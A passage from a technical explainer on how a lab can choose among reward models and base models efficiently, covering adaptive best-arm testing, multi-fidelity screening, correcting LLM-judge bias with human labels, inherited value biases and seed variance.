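which is about 1.67. On its worst problems, a procedure with a large budget therefore needs about two-thirds more tests than the oracle to reach the same error probability. For pass-or-fail results, the proven factor is at least 1.26. The two papers are compatible, because a constant factor of this size disappears when Balagopalan and colleagues ignore logarithms. In practice, no fixed-budget procedure is best for every set of candidates.

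### Experiments with language models

Zhou and colleagues tested UCB-E on six tables of existing results, each covering 103 to 205 language models or prompts and 784 to 1,546 questions. They revealed each result only when the method selected that test. They counted a pick as correct if it was nearly as good as the best or statistically indistinguishable from it. On one version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the adaptive methods always made a correct pick after running 8% of the tests, while methods that chose tests at random needed 80% to 90%.

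They also introduced UCB-E-LRF, which predicts the results of tests it has not run. It assigns one number to each model and one to each question, and estimates a missing result by multiplying the two. It then tests the chosen model on the question with the least certain prediction. On the hardest tables this saved about another 10% of all the tests, but on easy ones plain UCB-E did slightly better.

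Predictions can be biased, however, so Tolochinsky and colleagues designed PULSE to correct for this. PULSE adds up a model's known results and its predicted results on the remaining questions. Each time it tests a question, it uses the difference between the actual and predicted result to correct the total. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. If predicted and actual results have a correlation of ρ, ideal weighting multiplies the variance by at most 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it.

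Tests of PULSE used results from 4,400 models on six benchmarks. The older half of the models supplied data for the predictions, and the procedure had to find the best of 1,000 newer ones. The gap between the top two was set at about 1, 2 or 3 points, and each run was repeated 500 times. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. A version that treated predictions as real results did worse than using no predictions.

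Tests on different models can also differ in price. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) accounts for this with a Gittins index for each candidate. The index is how high an alternative's guaranteed score would have to be before it made sense to stop testing that candidate. It is higher for candidates that look good, have uncertain scores or are cheap to test. The procedure tests the candidate with the highest index, and stops when that candidate has already answered every question. If a recommendation is needed earlier, it picks the candidate with the highest estimated score minus one standard deviation, so a lucky start counts for less.

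On tables with 103 to 1,500 candidates, this method often found one that was almost as good as the best while using 1% to 2% of the resources needed to run every test on every candidate. Its stopping rule usually ended testing at 1% to 10% of that total. The underlying policy is optimal if the normal approximations hold and the lab can recommend only fully tested candidates. This optimality is an average over a Bayesian prior, so it does not limit the error probability for any particular set of candidates.

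Tests cost more when they need human judgments. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) replayed 37 campaigns in which people had graded machine translations, with an average of 15 systems and 570 items. It measured how well each allocation method reproduced the full ranking, giving most weight to the top places. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, equal allocation averaged 0.924 and the adaptive methods averaged 0.943 to 0.951.

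One of the best methods, also one of the simplest, chose each system with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader got twice as many items as the runner-up and three times as many as the third. With 8,000 items and eight candidates, the leader would get about 2,900 and the last about 370. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, used adaptive allocation for live human evaluation in 2026.

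The savings in these experiments are consistent with the lower bound of 23,500 tests. The bound applies to finding the model with the best true score over unlimited items, whereas the goal in most of the experiments was to find the best model on a fixed benchmark. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 2,000 tests are enough to rank any two models exactly, however close their scores are. The experiments also included many more candidates than a typical lab has, and most of the savings came from dropping weak ones early.

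### What carries over to reward models

All these experiments choose among language models, prompts or translation systems, not reward models. The same statistical methods apply to reward models, but how much of the evaluation budget they save depends on which part of a test uses the most of it.

When a judge has to assess each candidate's own pick, moving tests from weak candidates to strong ones saves money directly, and successive halving suits this task well. If the lab already has item-by-item results for older reward models on the same items, it could also try PULSE, though nobody has shown how well this kind of prediction works for reward models.

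Each label on a preference pair can be used to test every candidate, so the lab should instead choose which pairs to label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) addresses the equivalent problem for language models. Its method, Select-LLM, compares the models' unlabelled answers and selects for labelling the question on which the models most likely to be best disagree most. After each label, it updates the probability that each model is the best.

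Experiments with Select-LLM covered 156 models and 23 datasets, with 1,000 random sets of questions drawn from each dataset. Select-LLM needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model, and up to 84.8% fewer to find one close to it. Its probabilities come from an assumed formula with a tuned setting, so they do not guarantee an error rate.

The idea is especially simple for two reward models. If both prefer the same response in a pair, they are both right or both wrong, so labeling that pair cannot change the difference between them. In the earlier case of two candidates with a correlation of 0.5, the models disagree on only about 19% of pairs, so 8,000 labels would cover about 43,000 pairs. The standard error of the difference between A and B would be 0.21 points, compared with 0.48 for 8,000 randomly chosen labels, and a one-point gap would be almost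 five standard errors.

Scoring that many pairs would take an 8-billion-parameter reward model an hour or two at the speed Malik and colleagues report. The method works best after screening, because eight candidates rarely all agree when some are weak. The selected pairs are unusually hard, so accuracy on them does not measure the winner's overall accuracy.

### When equal allocation is better

Adaptive testing gains little when there are few candidates. With only two candidates whose results vary equally, it is best to split the tests evenly, though the lab can still run fewer tests by stopping early. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) gives a procedure for two candidates that tests both equally and comes close to the minimum number of tests.

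Equal allocation also makes sense when tests need little compute. Skipping some runs of Malik and colleagues' benchmark would save almost no compute, and running every candidate on the same items keeps the comparisons precise.

A lab that needs a full ranking should spread its test items across the candidates instead of concentrating them on the leaders. Zouhar and colleagues prove that if each candidate's place is weighted by importance, and all results vary equally, the ideal number of items for a candidate is proportional to the square root of its weight. Each candidate should therefore get the same number when every place matters equally, as it might if the lab wants to learn which training recipes fail as well as which one works best.

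Adaptive procedures also need results to come back quickly. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, choosing 128 tests at a time worked much worse than choosing 32, especially on hard problems. A lab that receives human labels in a few large batches therefore gains little from a rule that updates after every item.

### How adaptive testing goes wrong

If some items are easier than others, candidates tested on different numbers of items may get tests of different difficulty. Suppose the first 300 items are easy and raise every candidate's accuracy by five points. D is tested only on those items and has an expected score of 77%. A is tested on those and 2,000 more, and averages only about 76.7%, so D appears better.

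Zouhar and colleagues saw this effect when they arranged items from easy to hard. The score for Successive Rejects fell from 0.949 to 0.749, while the score for equal allocation fell only to 0.873. Fitting a separate difficulty for each item brought Successive Rejects back to 0.912. The simplest precaution is to shuffle the items and give them to all candidates in the same order. The lab can then compare any two candidates on the items both were tested on.

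Human judges may also grade more strictly as the weak candidates drop out, because the responses they see keep getting better. Zouhar and colleagues mention this risk but did not measure it. Mixing in some responses the judges have already graded would show whether their standards have changed.

A lab can also mislead itself by repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which is designed for a single check. If the lab compares two equally good candidates after every 100 items, up to 1,000 items each, at least one of the ten checks will show a "significant" difference about 19% of the time. Using such intervals for successive elimination can remove the best candidate far more often than the lab intended.

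Early elimination is riskiest when the budget is small, because each candidate is tested on too few items. With 8,000 items, successive halving tests each candidate on 333 in the first round and drops A in that round less than 2% of the time. With 800 items, it tests each on only 33 and drops A in the first round about 20% of the time, a mistake that later rounds cannot correct.

UCB-E can make the same mistake without formally eliminating a candidate. If A passes only 17 of its first 30 items, its optimistic score with a = 1 is about 75%. The other candidates' optimistic scores will probably settle at about 76%, so A may never get another test. Garivier and Kaufmann prevent this by requiring more tests of any candidate that has had too few. Their rule would give each of the eight candidates at least about 85 of the first 8,000 items. A lab can get similar protection by setting a minimum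 number of items per candidate in advance.

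## Combining cheap and expensive tests

The best-arm identification procedures described so far assume that every test measures the score the lab cares about. Benchmark items and best-of-N trials measure only indirectly how well a reward model trains a policy, but they can still rule out candidates if the lab can bound how far their results differ from that score.

### Several levels of test

Bandit researchers call this problem multi-fidelity best-arm identification. In the set-up used by Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, there are M levels of test, and one test at level m costs c_m. Each candidate has a true score μ_m at every level, and the best candidate is the one with the highest true score at the most expensive level, M. For every candidate,

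|μ_m − μ_M| ≤ ξ_m, with ξ_M = 0.

The lab knows the costs and the bounds ξ_m but not the scores. It wants to find the best candidate with error probability at most α, as cheaply as possible.

Poiani and colleagues prove that the average cost of any such procedure is at least

C* × ln(1/(2.4α)).

The part that depends on α is 2.12 for α = 5%. C* plays the same role as T* with one level of test, except that the lab divides its spending instead of its tests and only has to rule out alternatives that satisfy the bounds. For two candidates, one level and results with a standard deviation of 1, C* is 8c/gap², eight times the previous lower bound. The paper's procedure, MF-GRAD, approaches the minimum cost as α approaches zero. This guarantee does not cover moderate values of α such as 5%, although MF-GRAD did well in simulations at 1%.

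In one of those simulations, four weak candidates have true scores of 0.4 on a cheap test and 0.5 on an expensive one, while the best candidate has 0.5 and 0.6. A candidate's two scores can differ by at most 0.1, and the tests cost 0.5 and 5. Given its cheap score, a weak candidate can score at most 0.5 on the expensive test. The best candidate could score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so the lab needs expensive tests to show that it exceeds 0.5. The ideal plan spends 62% of the budget on expensive tests of the best candidate and about 10% on cheap tests of each rival. For normally distributed results, this plan costs about 30% as much as using the expensive test throughout.

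With two candidates, testing each at a single level is almost always best. Poiani and colleagues first stated this for any number of candidates, then corrected the theorem because their proof covers only two. Finding the right level may be harder than finding the best candidate.

### What a three-point bound rules out

Suppose the lab puts benchmark and policy results on the same scale, and a candidate's two results can differ by up to ξ = 3 points in either direction. A's policy might score 3 points below its benchmark accuracy while a rival's scores 3 points above. The lab can therefore drop a rival only if it trails A on the benchmark by more than 2ξ, or 6 points, plus an allowance for noise.

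| Candidate | True benchmark accuracy (%) | Possible policy result | Dropped if accuracies are known exactly? | Dropped after 1,000 items each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 73–79 | No | No |
| B | 75 | 72–78 | No | No |
| C | 74 | 71–77 | No | No |
| D | 72 | 69–75 | No | No |
| E | 70 | 67–73 | No | No |
| F | 68 | 65–71 | Yes | No |
| G | 65 | 62–68 | Yes | Yes |
| H | 60 | 57–63 | Yes | Yes |

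Even with unlimited items, the lab can safely drop only F, G and H, so the other five candidates must go on to best-of-N trials or policy training. E could at best tie with A, but no finite number of items could rule out a gap slightly below 6 points.

The last column uses the results from the screening example, where B led with 76.8%. The candidate with the best policy can have a true benchmark accuracy at most 6 points below any other candidate's. Adding Gupta's 4.5-point margin for noise raises the threshold to 10.5 points, so that candidate survives with probability at least 95%. Only G and H trail B by more than 10.5 points, so the other six candidates go on. With 8,000 labels shared by all eight candidates, the threshold falls to about 7.1 points, and the lab would usually drop F too.

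A best-of-N trial might come closer to the policy results. Suppose its bound is 1 point, and the lab runs 2,000 prompts on all six survivors. If any two candidates' results have a correlation of 0.5, and each screen has an error probability of 2.5%, the trial's threshold is about 4.4 points. The stricter first screen still drops only G and H. If the candidates' true best-of-N scores equaled their benchmark accuracies, the trial would usually drop E and F, leaving three or four for policy training.

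### Where the bound comes from

A lab rarely knows ξ but can estimate it from past reward models by recording how far each policy result differed from the one the lab predicted from the benchmark. A shift that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their ranking, so the lab can subtract the average discrepancy first.

However, the largest discrepancy in a small sample is a poor bound. If eight new candidates resemble n past ones, the chance that at least one of the eight exceeds every past discrepancy is 8/(n + 8). With 17 past training runs, the number Malik and colleagues made, that chance is 32%. Reducing it to 5% would take 152 past runs. New candidates may also differ from the old ones, as the Llama-based reward models did from the Tulu-based ones. In practice, the lab has to set ξ by judgment and should err on the high side.

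*Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed bound with one that shrinks as the lab uses the cheap test. This might suit a lab that grades responses with a language model and recalibrates it along the way. But the bound covers the average discrepancy over all the cheap results to date, including the early, badly calibrated ones.

Their procedure, TACC, first runs cheap tests on a candidate until the noise falls below a threshold. It then runs a few more if they would tighten the bound enough to be worthwhile, and otherwise switches to the expensive test. Together, the extra cheap tests can cost no more than one expensive test. They help with candidates that the cheap test can almost rule out. But the lab must know in advance how quickly the bound shrinks, and TACC's guarantee limits the cost of testing poor candidates, not the probability of a wrong final pick.

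### How a judge's errors change the order

An automatic judge is a language model that marks a candidate's pick right or wrong in place of a person. Suppose it passes a fraction p of the right picks and fails a fraction q of the wrong ones. A candidate with true accuracy b then has an average judge score of

b·p + (1 − b)(1 − q).

If p and q are the same for every candidate, the judge's errors multiply every gap between candidates by p + q − 1 and leave their order unchanged, as random labelling errors do. With p = q = 0.85, A's 76% becomes 68.2% and B's 75% becomes 67.5%.

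Judge errors that favour one candidate's style can reverse the candidates' ranking. Suppose B often picks fluent but wrong responses, and the judge marks only 80% of B's wrong picks as wrong. B's average rises to 68.8%, ahead of A's 68.2%, and testing more items only makes the lab more confident in the wrong ranking. If human annotators also prefer fluent responses, correcting the judge with their labels will not remove the bias.

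A judge that is weaker than the candidates can reverse their whole ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for tasks with two possible answers, when every candidate is right wherever the judge is right. Under that condition, a candidate disagrees with the judge only when the candidate is right and the judge is wrong, so each additional correct answer counts as a mistake. Suppose the judge picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, and reward models A, B and C do so 76%, 75% and 74% of the time. Scored by agreement with the judge, A gets 94%, B 95% and C 96%.

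A judge that usually agrees with humans can still rank two candidates in the wrong order. If the judge and humans agree on a fraction r of a candidate's items, the judge's average for that candidate can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 97% agreement, the error can be as large as 3 points (ξ = 3), so without further assumptions the judge can reliably order only candidates more than 6 points apart.

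### Correcting the judge with human labels

A lab can remove the judge's bias by having people label a random sample of the items. Let f be the judge's score for a candidate on one item and y the human label. If the lab has n items with both and N more with only a judge score, the corrected estimate is

(average of f over the N items) + (average of y − f over the n items).

The second average cancels the judge's bias on average, just as PULSE's correction does for predicted results. The variance is

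Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n,

compared with Var(y)/n for the human labels alone. When N is large, the correction helps only if y − f varies less than y. Otherwise it makes the estimate worse.

To prevent this, the lab can multiply every f by a weight. Dorner and colleagues give the ideal weight as Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)). The variance is then

(Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ²·N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels. With the ideal weight, the corrected estimate is never worse than the human labels alone, and it saves nothing when ρ is zero.

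The table shows what 1,000 human labels are worth when combined with unlimited judge scores. The candidate's true accuracy is 75%, and the judge makes errors at the same rate whether the candidate's pick is right or wrong.

| Agreement with human labels | Judge's average (%) | Equivalent human labels, no weight | Equivalent human labels, ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72.5 | 3,800 | 4,200 |
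| 85% | 67.5 | 1,300 | 1,720 |
| 75% | 62.5 | 800 | 1,250 |

Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when a state-of-the-art judge assessed much weaker models. A lab whose candidates are about as good as the best available judge should therefore expect modest savings.

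### How many labels to buy

Judge scores also cost money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of items that a lab should have people label under a fixed budget. If a human label costs c_h, a judge score costs c_g, and D is the average of (y − f)², the best share for the unweighted estimate is

√((c_g/c_h) × D / (Var(y) − D)).

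This applies when D is less than Var(y) × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Otherwise the judge saves nothing, and people should label every item.

For pass-or-fail scores, D is the share of items on which judge and human disagree. In one example, a candidate has 75% accuracy, a human label costs $1.30 and a judge score costs 1.5 cents. With 95% agreement, people should label about 6.5% of the items, which saves 63% compared with using human labels alone to reach the same precision. With 85% agreement, they should label 21%, and the saving is only 11%. Below about 81.5% agreement, there is no saving.

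The lab can save more by concentrating human labels on items where the judge is likely to be wrong. Ideally, the chance of labelling an item is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, capped at 1. When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, this rule needed about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive labels came from another language model, and the rule's settings came from earlier comparisons of other models. Without such data, they had to label all of the first 200 examples, and the improvement was smaller. Choosing items by uncertainty added little when the judge's estimated uncertainty hardly varied between items.

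Other papers extend the method. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of ratings needed of each kind. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, studies how to divide a budget among judges with different prices and reliabilities.

### Finding the best candidate with few human labels

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this correction to best-arm identification in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*. They first prove that no procedure using only judge scores is reliable when the judge's bias can differ between candidates. For any such procedure, there are two situations that produce the same judge scores but have different best candidates, and in at least one of them the procedure picks the wrong candidate at least half the time.

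A plain average of human labels can also be biased if the lab chooses which items to label by their judge scores. Suppose people check every pick that the judge failed but only 10% of those it passed. For a candidate with 75% accuracy and a judge with 85% agreement, the average human label would be about 45%. To correct this, the lab divides each difference y − f by the probability with which it chose that item for labelling, so each checked pass counts ten times. The lab has to choose items at random, record the probabilities and keep all of them above zero.

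Ao and colleagues' procedure repeatedly tests the current leader and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit. The probability that it sends a result to a person depends on how wrong the judge is likely to be. It stops when the leader's lower confidence limit is above every rival's upper limit. The confidence intervals stay valid however often the lab checks them.

In simulations where a human label cost 20 times as much as a judge score, choosing labels this way gave a 48% gain over labelling at a uniform rate, and overall savings reached 70% to 90%. The top two candidates were 10 points apart, so a lab with one-point gaps would need far more labels. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports a simulation in which selection by judge scores alone never found the best candidate.

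The later version also covers labels that several candidates share. On a preference pair, one human label can correct the judge's scores for all eight reward models, but in a best-of-N trial, a label on one response corrects the scores only for the candidates that picked it.

A good judge reduces the need for human labels but does not remove it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were biased, made strongly correlated errors, or all failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals remained valid in every case because their validity depends on random human checks, not on the judges' accuracy. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove that with an imperfect judge, an evaluator who chooses comparisons adaptively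 must keep sampling some at random. In their synthetic tests, using judge scores cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

### Dividing the budget between levels

A lab should budget for its tests from most to least expensive, starting with policy training. Each finalist needs at least two training runs because results vary with the random seed, so eight runs allow at most four finalists. The lab should then buy cheaper tests as long as they are likely to save more in training than they cost.

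In the example, the lab needs a noise margin of 2 points to have an even chance of dropping F on benchmark scores. That takes about 2,600 shared labels, which cost $3,300. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, two training runs of the size Malik and colleagues used cost about $3,100. The labels are therefore not worth buying just to drop F, but they would be if the policy cost ten times as much to train. Buying benchmark items to drop E is not worthwhile at any price, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the bound. If more candidates survive than the lab can afford to train, it can take the highest-scoring ones, but it loses the guarantee that the best candidate is among them.

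The lab should also check whether the ranking changes at the next level. If B's policy beats A's, the bound may still be right, since their benchmark scores are only a point apart. But if F's policy beats A's by more than chance could explain, the bound of 3 points was too small. The lab should then widen it and reconsider the candidates it dropped, starting with those closest to the threshold.

The lab can discover such a mistake only by testing a candidate that the bound ruled out. It can choose one dropped candidate at random and send it to the next level, which takes little compute when that level is a best-of-N trial. When the next level is policy training, the check requires a full training run, which may still be worthwhile if the lab plans to use the same bound for future choices.

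## Choosing the base model

The procedures described so far test reward models that already exist. A lab that trains its own has to choose a base model, and testing each candidate base requires training a reward model from it. The result depends on the training data, the settings and chance as well as on the base.

### How much the choice matters

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, were built on Meta's Llama 3 family. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested whether other bases would have done better. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using two methods. One was ordinary Bradley–Terry training on preference pairs. The other, regression, trained the reward model to predict annotators' ratings of each response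 on attributes such as correctness and coherence, and used a weighted sum of the predicted ratings as the reward. For each base and method, they tried ten learning rates, which control how strongly each training step changes the model. All the experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, or less than six for each of the roughly 800 runs.

Within each of three size groups, the best base scored 3 to 14 points higher on RewardBench than the Llama model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 improved on Llama most consistently. The table shows six of the larger bases, with their ranks among all 40.

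| Base model | Regression score (rank) | Bradley–Terry score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 (1) | 72.3 (3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 (2) | 76.1 (1) |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 (3) | 57.7 (33) |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.3 (4) | 60.9 (22) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 (7) | 68.7 (6) |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 (30) | 74.1 (2) |

Falcon3 10B ranks near the top with one training method and near the bottom with the other, and Phi-3-small does the reverse. Across all 40 bases, the two methods' published scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.31. Many of the Bradley–Terry scores are not far above the 50% that guessing gives on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry training, so some low scores probably reflect runs that went badly, not weak bases. Either way, a lab should compare bases using the training method it intends to use.

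### Predicting the best base from existing benchmarks

Developers publish benchmark scores for most language models, so a lab would save a lot of computing if those scores identified the best base model. Ahrabian and colleagues checked 33 common benchmarks and found that several had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy across the 40 base models. The correlation was highest for ANLI, a test of logical inference with deliberately tricky examples.

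The benchmarks did much worse when judged by how many of their top five or ten bases were also among the top five or ten for reward modelling. Even among benchmarks with at least two matches in the top five and at least seven in the top ten, the overlap was too low for any single benchmark to be a good way to choose a base.

As with the best-of-16 results, a high correlation across a wide range of models says much less about the best few. With regression training, the 40 scores run from 54 to 88 and have a standard deviation of about 8 points. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 predicts them with a typical error of

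8 × √(1 − 0.8²),

or about 5 points. That is accurate enough to separate a half-billion-parameter model from a nine-billion-parameter one. But the five best bases are within 4 points of one another, so the benchmark says little about their order. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the benchmark's top five out of 40 would include only about three of the real top five.

Ahrabian and colleagues improved the predictions by combining benchmarks in an elastic net, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It kept five features: two coding benchmarks (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), one for following instructions (IFEval), one for safety (ToxiGen) and the number of parameters. Averaged over the top five to ten bases, its ranking overlapped with the real one 18% more than the ranking from the most correlated single benchmark did. They fitted the final version to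 all 40 models and measured the overlap on the same 40, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new bases. The regression's average error was 3.2 points, still almost as large as the range of the top five. Adding estimates of what text each base had seen in pretraining reduced the error to 1.7 points.

### Post-training stages and family strengths

Most open models come in several versions. Developers pretrain the first on a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and often continue with preference training, such as DPO, and reinforcement learning (RL). Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several of these versions on the same mix of preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2.

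| Base model | Average | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after RL | 68.7 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
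| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Both families do better after post-training. Ahrabian and colleagues found the same on the older benchmark, where fine-tuning on example answers raised the score of a Llama-based reward model from 72.9 to 84.2. In their experiment, the later stages lowered the score, to 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after reinforcement learning, while in Malik's the score rose by half a point. A lab can be fairly confident in starting from a post-trained model, but it has to test which version is best for its own data.

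Qwen is unusually strong in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model scores 71.6, higher than the 69.9 that Malik and colleagues obtained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The pretrained Qwen also leads the other small base models, so its strength does not come only from post-training. With 183 mathematics prompts, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Qwen's ten-point lead over Llama is therefore probably real, while the changes between Tulu stages could be due to chance. The same Qwen reward model has the lowest safety score in the table, and a lab that required 85% on safety would have to reject it.

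The best base also depends on the preference data. Malik and colleagues used two datasets, one of 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project and one of 80,000 from Skywork. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by 5.7 points with only the Tulu data and by 6.0 with only the Skywork data. With both, Qwen led by half a point. A lab that compared the two bases on only one dataset would have greatly overestimated Llama's performance relative to Qwen's on the full mix.

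### Values that the reward model inherits

Two reward models can be about equally accurate and still prefer different things. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. It used 54 variations of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half of them asked for the worst thing instead. Each reward model scored a list of one-word answers that psychologists had classified. Some words, such as "success" and "ability", express agency, or individual achievement, and others, such as "love" and "friends", express communion, or relationships with people.

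When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call medium. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group is higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is easier to see in the ten highest-scoring words, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

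The ten reward models came from five developers and differed in more than their bases, so this comparison alone does not prove that the base causes the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again. The two language models also showed it before any reward-model training, in the probabilities they assigned to the same words, even in their pretrained-only versions.

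More preference data narrows the gap between base models but doesn't always close it. In a run on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the two bases came close together only at roughly 100,000 pairs. Changing the source of the data made little difference. Reward models based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and they still differed from both other families at 106,000 pairs. Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer used a method designed to preserve the base's language abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

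An accuracy benchmark can miss this because its items have right and wrong answers, whereas "love" and "freedom" are both acceptable answers to the question about the greatest thing. The experiments scored single words and did not test trained policies, so the size of the effect on a policy's longer answers is uncertain. But reinforcement learning could amplify even a small, consistent preference.

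### Why the same base can score differently twice

A random seed determines the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the reward model's new output layer, so changing only the seed produces a different reward model. A base model's true score is therefore its average over unlimited seeds as well as unlimited items.

Let τ be the standard deviation between seeds. If the lab trains s reward models from a base and tests them all on the same n items, the variance of their average score is roughly

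τ²/s + σ²/n.

The table gives the resulting standard errors in points for an illustrative τ of 1.5 points and an accuracy of 75%.

| Seeds | 500 items | 1,865 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

With one seed, no number of items can reduce the standard error below 1.5 points. Suppose A and B in the running example are base models with true scores of 76% and 75%. If the lab trains one reward model from each, the one from B will really be better about 32% of the time. With three seeds each, B's average will be higher about 21% of the time.

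Direct measurements suggest that τ is often below 1.5 points for reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model with five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.8 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.7 on RM-Bench, another accuracy benchmark. On RM-Bench's hard items, where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted, it was 1.2 points, and it rose to 2.5 when they reweighted the training data to reduce stylistic bias. Five seeds give only a rough estimate, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, which includes the illustrative value. Malik and colleagues' results include two pairs of reward models with the same listed settings, and the scores within each pair differ by about a point or less.

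Reward models with similar accuracy can prefer different responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy for each of three tasks. Among the 25 reward models for a given task and size, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.2 points. Yet on the summarisation and helpfulness tasks, two reward models from different copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

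*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) likewise found that ten identically configured reward models gave the same response widely varying scores. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores also varied, so the models differed by more than a constant. But the ten were separate output layers on one shared, frozen Gemma 2B model. Because the experiment left out any variation from retraining the underlying model, and measured disagreement in scores rather than in benchmark accuracy, it cannot supply a value for τ.

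Seed variation can be much larger when a lab trains language models. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests AI agents that improve language models, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, and the largest was 6.9. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the error from the limited number of test items. A lab that compares bases by training policies will therefore probably need more seeds than one that compares reward-model accuracy.

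### How many seeds a comparison needs

To detect a difference of Δ between two bases with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the lab needs about

s = 15.7 × τ²/Δ²

seeds for each. This counts only the variation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, applies this kind of calculation to runs with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 5 points. A 5-point gain then needs 16 seeds per configuration, and a 2-point gain needs about 99. It warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run, because that does not show how much a fresh run would differ.

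Reward models require a more manageable number of seeds. Detecting a 2-point difference takes three seeds per base if τ = 0.8 and nine if τ = 1.5.

Bechhofer's formula also works if each observation is a training run instead of an item. To choose among eight bases with δ = 2 points and α = 5% on a fixed benchmark, the lab needs 2 × 2.34² × τ²/δ² seeds per base. That is two seeds each (16 runs) if τ is 0.8, and seven each (56 runs) if τ is 1.5. It is therefore worth estimating τ first from a pilot with several seeds of one base, though other bases may vary more.

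Using the same seeds for every candidate does not seem to help the way using the same items does. Wang and colleagues compared their original and reweighted reward models seed by seed, and the standard errors of the differences were almost exactly what independent runs would have given.

### Giving every base the same tuning effort

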